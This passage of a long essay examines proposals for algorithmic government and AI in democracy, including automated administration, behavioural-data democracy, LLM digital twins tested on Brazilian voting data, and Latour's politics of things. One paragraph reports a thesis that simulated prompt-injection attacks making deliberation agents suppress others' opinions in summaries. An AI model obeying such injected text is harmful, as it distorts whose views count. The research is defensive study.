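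But the powerful can buy these tools too. Hughes mentions a company that uses data to identify influential legislators and sells the results to lobbyists, and replies that grassroots groups could use the same methods. Those groups would probably have less money and fewer staff to do so. Hughes also wants the machinery of government to have no consciousness or will of its own, partly because its interests would otherwise conflict with those of the people it governs.

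His comparison with bureaucracy leaves out a clerk's freedom to quietly bend a rule when she notices that it makes no sense in a particular case. Automation removes that freedom, as with Aneesh's bank teller, whose screen accepts only one kind of entry. Sparks and Jayaram and their critics disagree about whether this is a gain.

### The programmer's discretion

Somebody still has to write the code, and if officials can choose a system that reflects their priorities, their will seems to govern citizens as before. Sparks and Jayaram reply that something would still improve, because officials would have to decide in general terms and in advance. They cite the political theorist Frank Lovett, who argues that people under known rules can plan their lives and need not seek the favour of the powerful, even if the powerful wrote the rules.

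Sparks and Jayaram also think that an automated system can avoid transmitting its designers' will at all. For this, the people's representatives or their delegates would have to introduce the system, citizens would have to be able to contest its decisions, and it could weigh only factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan software that met none of these conditions would just encode the bankers' interests.

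Other writers who start from the same idea of freedom are much more worried. In an essay for the IEET, the institute that Hughes directed, Danaher sets out Hoye and Monaghan's argument that government by algorithm undermines freedom as non-domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that people are free only if they can hold both algorithms and their developers accountable. Sparks and Jayaram could accept that demand, since it resembles their own conditions. The disagreement is largely about how often real systems would meet those conditions.

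Sparks and Jayaram's conditions for acceptable software are nearly the same as Pettit's conditions for acceptable human discretion, which they found insufficient. If the right to contest a search does not free people from the police officer's will, it is unclear why the right to contest a program should free them from the programmer's. Sparks and Jayaram's best answer is that the programmer does not decide about anyone in particular. This difference matters when the code changes once a year after a public debate, but much less if an operator can change it overnight with a particular person in mind.

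Some theorists also deny that domination requires anybody's will. Dorothea Gädeke argues that it depends on unequal standing, which laws and social systems can create by themselves. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination gives the example of a mother who insists that her daughter take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. The ideology that the mother obeys may dominate them both. On this view, software that enforced a caste system with perfect consistency would dominate the lower castes even if no official had any discretion. Sparks and Jayaram respond by relying instead on the argument from equality, but automation would help here only if the laws themselves treated people as equals.

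Their premise that machines have no will also has an exception for highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", which they considered remote in 2022. But if Lazar is right that some chatbots already hold power, removing officials may put citizens under a new kind of power even before machines have anything like a will.

### Unforeseen cases and mercy

Fixed rules also go wrong in cases that nobody foresaw. The legal scholar Danielle Citron distinguishes rules, which set the outcome in advance, from standards, which leave room to fit the decision to the facts. "Drive at no more than 50" is a rule, and "drive carefully" is a standard. Citron concludes that "decisions best addressed with standards should not be automated". The philosopher Lisa Herzog discusses this view in *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) and gives the example of social work, where an important fact about a person's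 life may fit none of the categories on a questionnaire.

Sparks and Jayaram argue that a related defence of discretion shows at most that officials sometimes make better decisions, which does not make citizens less subject to their will. That is true, but it means weighing better decisions against freedom from officials' power. A family that loses its housing benefit because of a badly written rule may care little that no official had power over them. Legislators can correct the rule, but usually only after it has harmed someone.

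Language models complicate Citron's distinction because they can apply a loose standard to a case described in ordinary words. A model might well judge whether someone drove carefully. But people would find it harder to predict the model's judgement than to read a speed limit, and that judgement would depend heavily on how its developers had trained it. Systems that can handle more unforeseen cases offer less of the predictability that Sparks and Jayaram value.

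Mercy is a harder case, because the official knows what the rule requires and chooses not to apply it in full. A judge may give a lighter sentence to a man who is plainly sorry and looks after a sick mother. A strict neo-republican could object that this man depends on the judge's goodwill much as the slave depended on the master's, and that another judge might have disliked his manner. Legislators could write some mercy into the rules, for instance by reducing sentences for carers, but they could not list every good reason for leniency in advance. Some mercy therefore requires either a person with discretion or a machine with so much latitude that it no longer just applies rules.

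### Meeting officials as equals

Herzog bases a different objection on the political thinker Hannah Arendt, who thought politics depends on people meeting as distinct individuals, exchanging opinions and sometimes starting something new. Herzog thinks this can also happen at work and in public services. Software sorts people into categories, and people who want a different result cannot persuade the software and can only guess which inputs will produce that result. Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody", and Herzog thinks an algorithm is even less open to persuasion than a rule-bound clerk.

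One of Herzog's examples is a team of officials who meet every day to share out tasks and discuss cases. If an algorithm allocates the work instead, the team loses a chance to notice that its goals are wrong. Herzog expects such losses to fall mainly on lower-ranking workers and people who depend on public services, since executives are unlikely to automate their own meetings. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* similarly complains that when a human remains in the office but seldom overrides the machine, people lose the encounter in which an official acknowledges them as worthy of a decision.

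A defender of automation can reply that a benefit claimant and a caseworker rarely meet as equals. The claimant needs the money and the caseworker can refuse it, so their relation fails the eyeball test. Herzog accepts that private interests may influence officials' decisions, and suggests that a diverse group talking face to face may judge better than one person. She also welcomes algorithms for repetitive tasks, which could leave more time for real encounters. Part of her case is dated because it relied on AI being confined to narrow domains, but a more versatile machine would still not be a fellow citizen.

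Sparks and Jayaram concede part of this objection. They expect most people to feel uneasy about a machine that sends someone to prison, even if the sentence is perfectly just, and they doubt that a theory concerned only with removing bad relationships can explain why. They suggest that some relationships with people in power may be valuable. An official judges the citizen, but the citizen can also judge the official, who can feel the blame, so both are vulnerable, though not equally. People can criticise software, but it makes little sense to resent it, and its designers can often say, sometimes truthfully, that they did not foresee the result.

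Sparks and Jayaram compare this with marriage. Two spouses might share every decision fairly, but something would be missing if neither could be hurt by the other's reproach. They also note that many marriages full of mutual blame have been deeply unequal, so blame is not enough for equality. They are unsure whether it is necessary either, since "society, after all, isn't like a marriage". The concession still limits their conclusion, because if being able to blame officials is part of equality, removing officials takes away some equality too. The balance may differ between a parking fine and a prison sentence.

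### Paying for flood damage

Suppose the flood town's council votes for the basin and also promises 5,000 euros to every household that suffers "serious" flood damage before the basin is ready. An inspector visits each home and decides whether the damage is serious. She may be fair, but a resident who once insulted her at a council meeting has reason to try to please her, because she decides whether his household gets the money.

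The council could instead define serious damage as more than 30 centimetres of water indoors, install sensors, and have a smart contract pay residents the same night. Residents would know the rule before the storm and wouldn't need to impress the inspector. But the contractor who installs the sensors would gain some of the inspector's power. If he mounted them ten centimetres too high in the eastern district, homes with 35 centimetres of water would get nothing, and residents might not find out why for months.

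Suppose a council uses software to decide who receives flood payments, based on a sensor's reading of water depth. Sewage comes up through the drain of a basement flat and ruins everything a family owns, but the water never rises above 20 centimetres, which is too shallow to qualify. Unless the council has provided for appeals, it can change the definition only for the next flood. An inspector would have paid the family at once. She might also have noticed that half the street had the same blocked drain, which the software had no instruction to look for.

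The council could combine the two systems. The software would automatically pay every claim above the threshold, and the inspector would visit only the households it had refused. She could grant money but not take it away. Most residents would then have no need to please her. The family in the basement would still depend on her goodwill, but they could at least show her the flat.

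## Democracy through behavioural data and digital twins

The software that Sparks and Jayaram defend applies laws that people have already made. Three other proposals would use software earlier, to find out what people want. The Japanese philosopher Hiroki Azuma would show governments the desires that people reveal online. The economist Yusuke Narita would let algorithms derive the government's goals from such data and then choose the policies. César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, would give each citizen a digital twin that votes on their behalf. All three think elections collect too little information. A flood town resident who picks one of five parties every four years tells the government almost nothing about whether she prefers the wall or the basin.

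### Azuma's General Will 2.0

Azuma's book *General Will 2.0* starts from Rousseau's distinction between the "will of all", which is the sum of what individuals want for themselves, and the "general will", which concerns the common interest. Rousseau wrote that if the pluses and minuses among individual wills cancel out, the sum of the remaining differences is the general will. Azuma takes this arithmetic literally. Teraoka (2017) explains in *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility* that Azuma compares the will of all to scalars, which have only a size, and the general will to vectors, which also have a direction. If one resident wants a tax raised by three points and another wants it cut by two, the sizes of their wishes add up to five, but with their directions included the result is a rise of one.

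Rousseau also wrote that the general will would emerge if well-informed citizens had no communication with one another. Azuma concludes that the general will doesn't depend on discussion and belongs to the order of things. By things he means records, whereas in Bruno Latour's object-oriented democracy they are disputed objects that bring people together. Azuma thinks Google already keeps the necessary records, because it stores traces of what people wanted long after they have forgotten it.

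Azuma does not want this database to govern alone. Roth and Schäfer, in *Rousseau meets Azuma*, an imagined conversation that draws on the book, describe how he began with a democracy run entirely on such data but changed his mind while writing the book as a series of essays. In the final model, the government stands between the database and ordinary public debate and uses each to check the other. In the lecture *How Will the Internet Change the World?*, Azuma (2013) compared public feeling to money. A government cannot carry out even an excellent policy without funds or against people's feelings.

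Azuma's prototype is Niconico, a Japanese site where viewers' comments run across the video. If a council broadcast its meetings this way, councillors would see the public's mood while they argued and would have to take it into account. The comments would not count as votes, so people would still deliberate and decide. Azuma thinks a large society needs some kind of political elite to do this. In the lecture, he added that the state may have to monitor the desires visible online and sometimes restrain them, for example when hate speech could lead to violence. He acknowledged the danger to free speech.

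Roth and Schäfer doubt that Rousseau supports Azuma's argument. In the French of his time, "communication" could mean a connection between people, and they think Rousseau was worried about factions and lobbying. On their reading, the general will is a commitment to live together as a community, which is more than people express by pressing "like" on Facebook. Azuma could argue without Rousseau, but he would then need another reason why aggregated desires should limit what a government does.

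### Narita's democracy without elections

In *Democracy in the 22nd Century*, Narita (2022) argues that nothing in Japan will change even if young people vote, and that changing the rules of politics matters more. He says democracies have done badly on the economy and in the COVID-19 pandemic, and he blames the internet and social media more than foolish voters. Under the heading "Democracy is the Transformation of Data", he treats an election as a device that turns data about what people want into a decision. Another device might do the same with better data.

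Narita would reduce elections to one source of data among many, alongside what people say and how they react in daily life. Algorithms would then work in two stages:

1. They infer from all the data what people care about, and set the government's objectives accordingly.
2. They use evidence about the effects of past policies to choose the ones that best meet those objectives.

People would mainly step in to reject bad choices.

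The first stage distinguishes Narita's proposal from Sætra's, in which people give the decision box its goals. This stage is also much harder to test. The next flood can show whether the system was wrong to predict that the basin would halve the damage, but not whether it gave too little weight to the shopkeepers' worries. Somebody has to choose how much weight to give ballots relative to, say, the stress in people's voices, because the data don't determine it.

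The right to reject bad choices also needs a procedure. If any single citizen could block a policy, the government could do very little. If blocking one takes a majority, citizens have to vote after all and follow politics closely enough to know when to do so.

### Hidalgo's digital twins

In the TED talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*, Hidalgo starts from low turnout. Median turnout in presidential elections around the world was 67% over the previous 30 years, and in elections to the European Parliament it was 42%. Hidalgo proposes keeping elections but letting software do much of the voting. Each citizen would have a personal agent that learned their views and took part in decisions without a politician in between. The term "digital twin" comes from industry, where engineers use a model of a machine to predict how the real one will behave. *Digital Twins and Democracy* (2023) critically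 examines the attempt to use this technology in politics.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) explain in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* that a digital twin could read every proposal for a voter, allowing her to support policies one by one. Parties instead offer policies in bundles, which saves voters from judging each proposal separately. But a voter may like one party's flood plan and another's tax plan, and no party has to offer the combination she wants.

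In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes a newer version in which everyone's agents together process each bill and vote on it. Owners decide how much freedom their agents have and can intervene. They would therefore keep the final say over their own votes, although someone would still have to write the bills.

Gudiño and colleagues point out that in augmented democracy each citizen would control their own agent, rather than being represented by a single AI politician. They also think competition between suppliers of language models reduces the risk that one company manipulates the vote. The idea of an AI politician has been more popular in surveys than at elections. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. But an "AI mayor" candidacy in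 Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

### Testing language models as citizens' agents

The best-documented test, by Gudiño and colleagues, is already dated because it used models from 2024 or earlier. Its data came from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers chose between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. The data contained 8,719 choices by 267 people.

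The researchers randomly split the participants in half. They trained six language models further on the choices of one half, then asked each to predict the choices of the other half from short profiles that included age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Guessing would be right half the time. LLaMA-2, the best model, was right 76.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%. BERT, an older and smaller model tested for comparison, barely beat guessing.

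The study also compared the models with a simple rule that people always choose their own side's policies. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's policies and a policy from outside his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models also predicted choices between two policies of the same candidate, where the rule doesn't apply, with 65% to 77% accuracy.

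These are good results for so little information, but the software was not really a digital twin of any individual, because two people with the same profile would have received the same predictions, however much they disagreed. All six models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education. Some predictions changed when the researchers reversed the order of the two options.

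The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers gave each policy a win rate, the number of times people chose it divided by the number of times it appeared in a pair. They then measured how closely the win rates in a small sample matched those in the full group, with 100% meaning a perfect match. A sample of 5% of participants scored about 30%, and adding the models' predictions for other people raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 points. The full group was the 267 volunteers, so the test does not show that the method would work for Brazil.

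*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), extends this work to parties and to attacks. It builds an agent for each lawmaker from Swiss parliamentary records and lets the agents of one party deliberate to form a twin of the party. A citizen can say that her twin has misjudged her, but a party's members disagree with one another, so it is harder to say what a correct twin of the party would be.

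Gudiño-Rosero simulated the attacks with data from a 2023 deliberative experiment in the United Kingdom. The simulated attackers used prompt injection, which is text written to change a language model's behaviour, for instance to make it suppress other people's opinions in a summary. The attacks' success varied with the balance of opinion and the attackers' rhetoric, and reasoning made the models more robust. The thesis repeats the 2024 accuracy figures for individual voters. A current model might well exceed 77%, but that would not show that it is equally accurate for every group.

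### How errors change a majority

Digital twins that are 75% accurate can preserve or reverse a vote's result, depending on whose twins are wrong. Suppose 52% of voters support a proposal and every twin has a 75% chance of voting as its owner would. Supporters' twins provide 39 percentage points of support (75% of 52), and opponents' mistaken twins add 12 (25% of 48). Measured support is 51%, so the proposal still passes.

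If digital twins mispredict both sides' votes at the same rate, the majority's lead shrinks but reverses only by chance. If their errors were independent, the minority would win about 22% of the time in a town of 1,000 voters and almost never in a country of millions.

Now suppose the twins are right for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents. Supporters' twins provide 36.4 points and opponents' mistaken twins 9.6, so measured support is 46% and the proposal fails. In general:

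measured support = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

Here s is true support, p is accuracy for supporters and q is accuracy for opponents. The twins' average accuracy is still almost 75%, so publishing only the average would hide the difference between p and q from voters. A larger electorate does not help, because the errors favour one side. The Brazilian results suggest that such gaps are realistic. If people without a college education are more likely to support a proposal, their twins' lower accuracy could defeat it.

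Officials who knew both error rates could correct the total. Here, they would subtract 20 from 46 and divide by 0.5, which gives 52. But to learn the error rates, they would have to ask a random sample of people what they think, and they could then use that sample as a poll. The correction also wouldn't fix individual twins' wrong votes.

A supporter of digital twins can reply that elections produce similar errors. If the same 52% support the proposal but only 35% of them vote, compared with 50% of its opponents, it gets only 43% of the votes. Turnout in this example is about 42%, the same as Hidalgo's European figure. Imperfect twins may represent non-voters better than an election that leaves them out.

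*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examines this use, with AI representing people who abstain. "Fair" voting methods, which aim to give different groups a reasonable share of the winning projects, were more resilient to the AI's biases and inconsistencies than the standard majority method. They were also better at preserving winning projects that would have lost without the abstainers' AI votes. Even so, the study concludes that human participation is irreplaceable. These methods can share projects between groups only when the budget covers several, and the flood town can afford only one.

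### Behaviour and judgement

A resident of a flood town may watch videos of collapsing houses until midnight and still think that the school roof should come first. People's behaviour shows something about what they want at that moment, but a political choice also involves what they think is right after considering other people's interests. Azuma himself said that people often satisfy a desire and then wonder why they spent money on it. He added that representative democracy restrains passing desires because replacing politicians takes years.

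Roth and Schäfer also point out that people often write online to stay in touch with friends, so what they write may not be a political statement. They ask whether anyone has the right to treat it as one without consulting the people who wrote it.

Teraoka defends Azuma by arguing that deliberation leaves out people who are uninterested in politics, and that the way society is organised may cause their lack of interest. The database would include their desires even though they never meant to contribute. This is a good reason for a government to look at the data. If many people in one street search for "mould behind wallpaper", the council may discover a problem that nobody reported. But including these people is a much weaker reason to count their searches as support for the basin. The objection is therefore more serious for Narita, whose algorithms would set objectives from such data, than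 for Azuma, who uses the data as a constraint.

Digital twins can avoid part of the problem by learning from people's answers to political questions. In the Brazilian test, participants had compared actual policies. A company that wanted to save people the trouble of answering might still build their twins from shopping and browsing records.

### Predicting a vote and casting one

Even a perfect prediction of a vote is different from a vote. If a man's sister knows that he would sell his car for 8,000 euros, she still can't sell it without his permission. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and should not be automated, and that language models should therefore be kept out of formal decisions. Someone who cares only about getting the result that voters want has less reason to object to replacing votes with accurate predictions.

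*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* adds that voting makes people's equality visible, because anyone can understand that each ballot counts once and observers can watch the count. When a language model combines people's views, nobody may be able to check whether it gave them equal weight. This objection is weaker against twins that each cast a single vote, because observers could still count the votes, though they could not see whether some people's twins had got their views wrong.

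Hidalgo and Lavi can reply that permission turns a prediction into a legitimate vote. People already authorise others to act for them, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* mentions proposals for AI proxies to vote on behalf of investment funds. If a man tells his sister to sell something he owns for 8,000 euros or more, the sale is his decision even if he is asleep when it happens. Similarly, a citizen could tell her AI agent how to vote on taxes and require it to ask her about anything else.

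The reply works only if the permission is real. It doesn't cover people who abstain and receive an AI representative they never asked for, since some may have abstained on purpose. It is also weaker when the owner does not know what the agent does. *Let Siri or Alexa vote for us?* accepts that people cannot fully control an automatic process, but asks them to design its framework and values so that the results still come from the popular will. Citizens would then have a say over how the agents work but would no longer make each decision themselves.

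### Changing one's mind

A digital twin learns from its owner's past opinions. A shopkeeper from the old centre might favour the flood wall until a nurse describes carrying patients out of flooded flats in the eastern district. If both leave the vote to their twins, they may never have that conversation, and the shopkeeper's twin will correctly predict an opinion that the conversation would have changed.

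One response is to also delegate deliberation to AI representatives, which *Habermolt* (2026) explores. In a transcript on SayIt, an online archive, a speaker describes software that interviews people, builds digital twins of them and has the twins deliberate. The speaker accepts that it produced extremely good policies but compares this to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us.

If deliberation is supposed to make people better citizens, they would lose that benefit by having digital twins deliberate for them. This matters less if a town just wants a good flood plan, but the quality of the plan still partly depends on what people learn from one another. If a shopkeeper's twin changes position after an exchange with a nurse's twin, the change may correctly predict what the shopkeeper would have decided, or it may result from an argument that would never have moved him. The town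 could find out which only by having the shopkeeper and the nurse talk to each other.

*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) therefore urges developers to use AI to promote human understanding and deliberation. Taiwan's participatory platforms similarly use software to help people see where they agree. Digital twins could also have a smaller role in testing designs for deliberative bodies, such as different ways of selecting participants, which Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues consider in *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*. A mistake there would lead to a badly designed meeting, which is easier to correct than a bad law.

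### Choosing the data and the objective

An algorithm's estimate of what the public wants depends on the data it receives. Roth and Schäfer note that people with poor internet access would have less influence over Azuma's database. They add that a display of public opinion reflects its designer's choices. A map of flood worries that counts messages will emphasise the residents who write most, and might point to a different district than a map that counts worried households.

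Digital twins have the same problem with their questions. The Brazilian participants could choose only among policies that Lula or Bolsonaro had already proposed, so even a perfect twin could not vote for a policy that wasn't on the list.

Supporters can reply that human politics has agenda-setters too, and that software can make their choices easier to inspect. Gudiño and colleagues want developers to consider what rules on open code and open data such systems need, because companies keep the training data of many models secret. Publishing the code would help with some problems. If a system weighed a ballot ten times as heavily as an online comment, the town could see that in the code, but it would still have to decide whether that weighting was right.

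Competition between suppliers also protects voters less than it seems to. All six models in the Brazilian test were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, so a conservative voter who switched from one model to another would still have had a less reliable agent than a liberal using the same one.

### Three ways to choose between the wall and the basin

In Azuma's version, the town's councillors might debate the wall while a screen shows that thousands of people in the eastern district are searching for flood insurance. They could still vote for the wall, but they would know how angry the district's residents were likely to be.

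Narita's algorithm might also detect that most residents' phones, including those from the eastern district, are in the old centre during the day. It could infer that the whole town values the centre highly, make protecting it the main objective and choose the wall. But many people go there only because they work in the shops, and they may care much more about their homes.

Suppose Hidalgo's twins vote for the town's 3,000 voters, of whom 1,560, or 52%, prefer the basin. The twins vote correctly for 70% of those who prefer the basin and 80% of the 1,440 who prefer the wall. The basin then gets 1,380 votes and the wall 1,620, so the wall wins although most voters prefer the basin.

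The town could give everyone a week to check their twin's vote and correct it. The twins of 468 basin supporters voted for the wall, and the twins of 288 wall supporters voted for the basin. If both groups correct errors at the same rate, the basin wins only if more than two thirds of these people correct their twin's vote. If that many people check every vote, the town probably has less need for twins. If only a few people check, the wall wins, and most of the residents whose twins voted wrongly never find out.

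## Democracy organised around things

A digital twin can choose between the wall and the basin, but it cannot report that the wall would push floodwater onto a village downstream. The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour wanted politics to start from complications like this one. In *From Realpolitik to Dingpolitik*, Latour (2005) argues that most political passions concern particular things, while political theory has dealt mainly with opinions and positions. According to a blog summary by Cassegard (2011), Latour criticises political philosophers from Hobbes to Habermas for neglecting things and calls for an "object-oriented democracy". The essay's title plays on the German *Ding*, or "thing", an old word for an assembly that survives in the name of Iceland's parliament, the Althing. "Object-mediated democracy" is a looser description of this and related ideas, not the name of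 an established school.

The wall is an object with a length, a height and a price, but it is also a thing in Latour's sense: a dispute involving shopkeepers, contractors, insurers, the village downstream and the people who study the river. They don't have to agree on anything, only to care about the same wall. This makes Latour's things quite different from Azuma's stored records.

### Speaking for a river

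Latour's *Outline of a Parliament of Things* (2018), written in 1994, starts from two meanings of "representation". Members of parliament represent voters, and scientists represent things that cannot speak for themselves, such as rivers, by describing them faithfully. Modern democracies keep these activities apart. Politicians debate values inside parliament, experts supply facts from outside, and officials go between them. Latour thinks this lets the officials monopolise power, because they can present a political choice as a technical finding. An official in the flood town would be doing this if she announced that the model requires a wall when nobody had voted to measure damage in euros.

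Latour's main example comes from the Amazon, where botanists and soil scientists disagreed about whether the forest was advancing on the savannah or the savannah on the forest. The researchers needed soil drills and colour charts. They also needed a landowner who lent them forest because he wanted to manage his pasture, a French agency that paid for the Land Rover, and a Brazilian state willing to let the agency in. Politics and science had been entangled since the forest clearing began. In the 1950s a soil scientist successfully turned forest land into lasting pasture in experiments and generalised the result to the whole Amazon basin, but no developer has since found soil as favourable as his.

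The Amazon case is good evidence that governments base plans on scientific claims that should be debated more than they are. It does not show that winning the debate makes a claim true, because the pastures would have failed even if the soil scientist had persuaded everyone in Brazil.

Latour would bring everyone into a single forum, where a hydrologist who speaks for the river is in much the same position as a councillor who speaks for a district. Others can ask whether either represents their constituents faithfully and who gave them the right to speak. Such disputes are settled for the time being by tests, which may mean new measurements for the hydrologist or an angry meeting for the councillor. Turnbull's *The Thing and its Politics* describes Latour's approach as one that allows things to "speak for themselves". In the 1994 essay, though, the non-humans stay silent and people speak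 for them, which is why Latour puts so much weight on checking what those people say.

### The two houses

In *Politics of Nature*, Latour (2004) argues that scientific facts should enter politics through due process. He criticises the use of "nature" to cut political debate short, for example by saying that the river simply needs a wall. He proposes instead a procedure with two houses, described in the book's closing summary, which is transcribed in Philobiblon's *Notes from Bruno Latour Politics and Nature*. One house has the power to take into account and decides what the community must consider. The other has the power to put in order, which means ranking those matters and giving them a place. Each house must meet two requirements.

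| House | Requirement | What it demands | In the flood town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking into account | Perplexity | Stay open to what nobody expected | The hydrologist reports that the wall would raise the water downstream |
| Taking into account | Consultation | Hear those who can say whether and how it matters | Villagers, engineers and residents question the report |
| Putting in order | Hierarchy | Rank the newcomer among existing concerns | Members weigh the village against the town's shops and homes |
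| Putting in order | Institution | Treat the result as settled for now | Every later flood plan has to include the village |

Latour divides the usual sequence, in which experts establish the facts and politicians then apply values, into four tasks. The work on facts becomes perplexity and institution, since a fact begins as a surprise and ends as something people take for granted. The work on values becomes consultation and hierarchy, which come between the two. On this view, somebody who closes a debate with "the data are clear" has jumped from the surprise to the settled fact and skipped consultation and hierarchy.

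Suppose that under this procedure a hydrologist speaks for the river, a technician for the sensors and an engineer for the forecasting model. The engineer gives the familiar estimates that the wall would prevent 900,000 euros of damage a year and the basin 600,000. The technician objects that the gauge in the eastern district was broken during two of the worst storms, so the model has underestimated the flooding there. Correcting for this raises the basin's figure to 800,000. The hydrologist adds that the wall would cause 200,000 euros of damage downstream, which reduces its net benefit to 700,000. These corrections put the basin ahead without anyone changing their values.

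The ranking house still has to decide whether to count damage in a village that pays the town no taxes. If it leaves the village out, the wall leads again, by 900,000 euros to 800,000.

A good public inquiry might also have found the broken gauge. Latour's procedure differs mainly in bringing together people like the technician and a councillor, who in most towns would never meet, and in adding a power to follow up, so that the community learns from what it has tried. *Composing the Cosmos with Bruno Latour* describes the resulting community as one that stays open to newcomers, human or otherwise. Latour also prefers mistakes on a small model to mistakes on a large one, and wants procedures to stop people making irreversible choices at the wrong scale. The town can try temporary barriers on one street, but it would find it much harder to learn from a trial on a tenth of a basin.

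### Publics that form around an issue

Latour's two houses need someone to convene them, but the sociologist Noortje Marres, who wrote for the 2005 exhibition catalogue that Latour's essay introduced, is more interested in how people come to gather at all. She builds on the American philosopher John Dewey, who in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) defined a public as the people indirectly affected by others' dealings, seriously enough that somebody has to look after the consequences. In Marres's version, a public forms when an issue entangles people and existing institutions fail to deal with it. Its members may share no community and want incompatible things, but they cannot avoid one another.

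The villagers downstream belong to the wall's public in this sense, although they have no vote in the town. Software can produce a public too. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust teachers' estimates of students' grades, because the pandemic had stopped the exams. Students whose grades had been lowered, many of whom had little else in common, protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm within days.

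This account is better at explaining why people gather than what they are entitled to. A public can be vocal and still be wrong. People also have to notice a problem before they can gather around it, and if the flood software undervalued the eastern district slightly every year, its residents might never find out.

### What happened on the junk playgrounds

Some researchers go further than Latour's idea of spokespersons for things and explore whether objects themselves can take part in democracy. In *Objects as Participants in the Democratic Assemblage*, Asenbaum and Poulsen (2025) draw on observations from junk playgrounds, where people handle discarded materials in response to a political question. They report that the objects resisted, invited and transformed the people using them, and they argue for more playful democratic engagement.

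This kind of invitation can be very simple. *Revisiting the Junk Playground* describes an experiment in which two girls who had been watching joined in before the playground had officially opened, while the designer was still scattering materials. *The Junk Playground As Agora* argues that participation built on rational discourse leaves people out, and that working with materials could include more of them. At a playground in the flood town, residents might build a model of the valley from planks and plastic sheeting, pour in a bucket of water and see it collect where nobody had expected. Someone who never speaks at council meetings, such as a carpenter, might have the best idea in the group.

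Observation can show that materials change what people do and who joins in, but not that a plank participates as a person does, because "the plank resisted" may only mean that it was too heavy to lift. To learn whether people would have had the same ideas by talking around a table, researchers would need to run events with and without the materials and compare them.

In *Democracy's 'things' should be added to the data mountain of democracy*, Gopnik describes halls that Median communities built in western Iran from about 800 BCE. The builders set the columns closer together than the available roof beams required, which suggests the columns had some purpose besides holding up the roof. Gopnik argues that a community's material things can be active participants in democracy. Even if that is too strong, a hall affects how people meet in it, just as a consultation website with two menu entries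 affects what people can ask for.

### A spokesperson for the software, or a vote

If an automated system is one of the things in dispute, Latour's approach gives it a spokesperson. The engineer tells the flood town's residents what the model predicts, how often it has been wrong and which data went into it, and they and the technician can challenge her. This probably helps the residents more than it helps the model, because someone now has to explain the model in public.

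Giving the model a vote would be a different step, because its output would then help to decide what the town should aim for as well as predict what is likely to happen. Someone would also have to cast that vote. If the engineer cast it in addition to her own vote as a resident, she would have something very like the second vote that Mill wanted for the educated. A town could avoid this by letting spokespersons speak but allowing only residents to vote.

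A chatbot connected to the river's gauges could also answer questions in the first person, as "the river", and some residents would enjoy that more than a talk by a hydrologist. They could check what it told them about water levels, but if it said that the river wanted room to flood, they could check only the choices of the people who designed it.

### Could software belong to the people?

A system with its own vote would be a member of the demos, the people who govern or choose those who do. Democratic theorists mostly define the demos in one of two ways. The "all-affected" principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the "all-subjected" principle includes everyone whom the decision binds. Political theorists who have applied these principles to AI conclude that neither settles whether an AI system belongs to the demos, because one must also say what kind of being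 can count as affected or bound.

Political decisions affect software, since a government can restrict or ban it, but it is less clear whether software has interests. The philosopher John Basl argues that goal-directed machines have interests in a thin sense, as organisms without feelings do. But if such interests were enough for a vote, viruses would deserve one too. Kim Angell counts only the interest in leading an autonomous life. This excludes the flood model, but it also excludes children, and it would be odd to give their interests no political weight. A third possibility is to count the interests of any conscious being, which would include children and some animals, but would include AI only if it became conscious.

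The all-subjected principle gives even more varied results. Robert Goodin treats being bound by the law as a purely formal matter. On that reading, anything the law recognises as a legal person could qualify, and legislators can recognise almost anything. New Zealand has made a river a legal person, and in 2017 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for sophisticated machines. Software could then join the demos through a change in the law alone.

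On a stricter reading, the member must be able to follow the law and recognise its authority as legitimate. Henry Prakken's 2017 study of Dutch traffic law found that self-driving cars would struggle to follow the law, because traffic rules conflict and use vague terms. Automated systems have since become much better at handling vague language. Whether a system can recognise legitimate authority is harder to assess, because doing so takes moral judgement, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine that behaves exactly like a moral agent is one.

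The most plausible membership test combines the two principles, requiring both a capacity for political judgement and interests that deserve political concern. A machine that could suffer but not form a political opinion would have a claim to protection, as a dog does. One that judged laws expertly might deserve a hearing, but it would have no stake in the result if nothing could go well or badly for it. The flood model meets neither requirement. Even a machine that met both would be hard to fit into a system of one person, one vote, because its owner might run a thousand copies of it the night before an election.

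### Who checks the spokespersons?

Unlike voters, who can dismiss a councillor, a river cannot dismiss a hydrologist who misrepresents it. A politics of things could therefore hand power to whoever owns the laboratories, sensors and models. Lash (1999), in *Objects that Judge*, reads Latour as arguing for the rights of the object and calls him the spokesperson for the "parliament of things". This description raises the same problem of who authorises a spokesperson for things.

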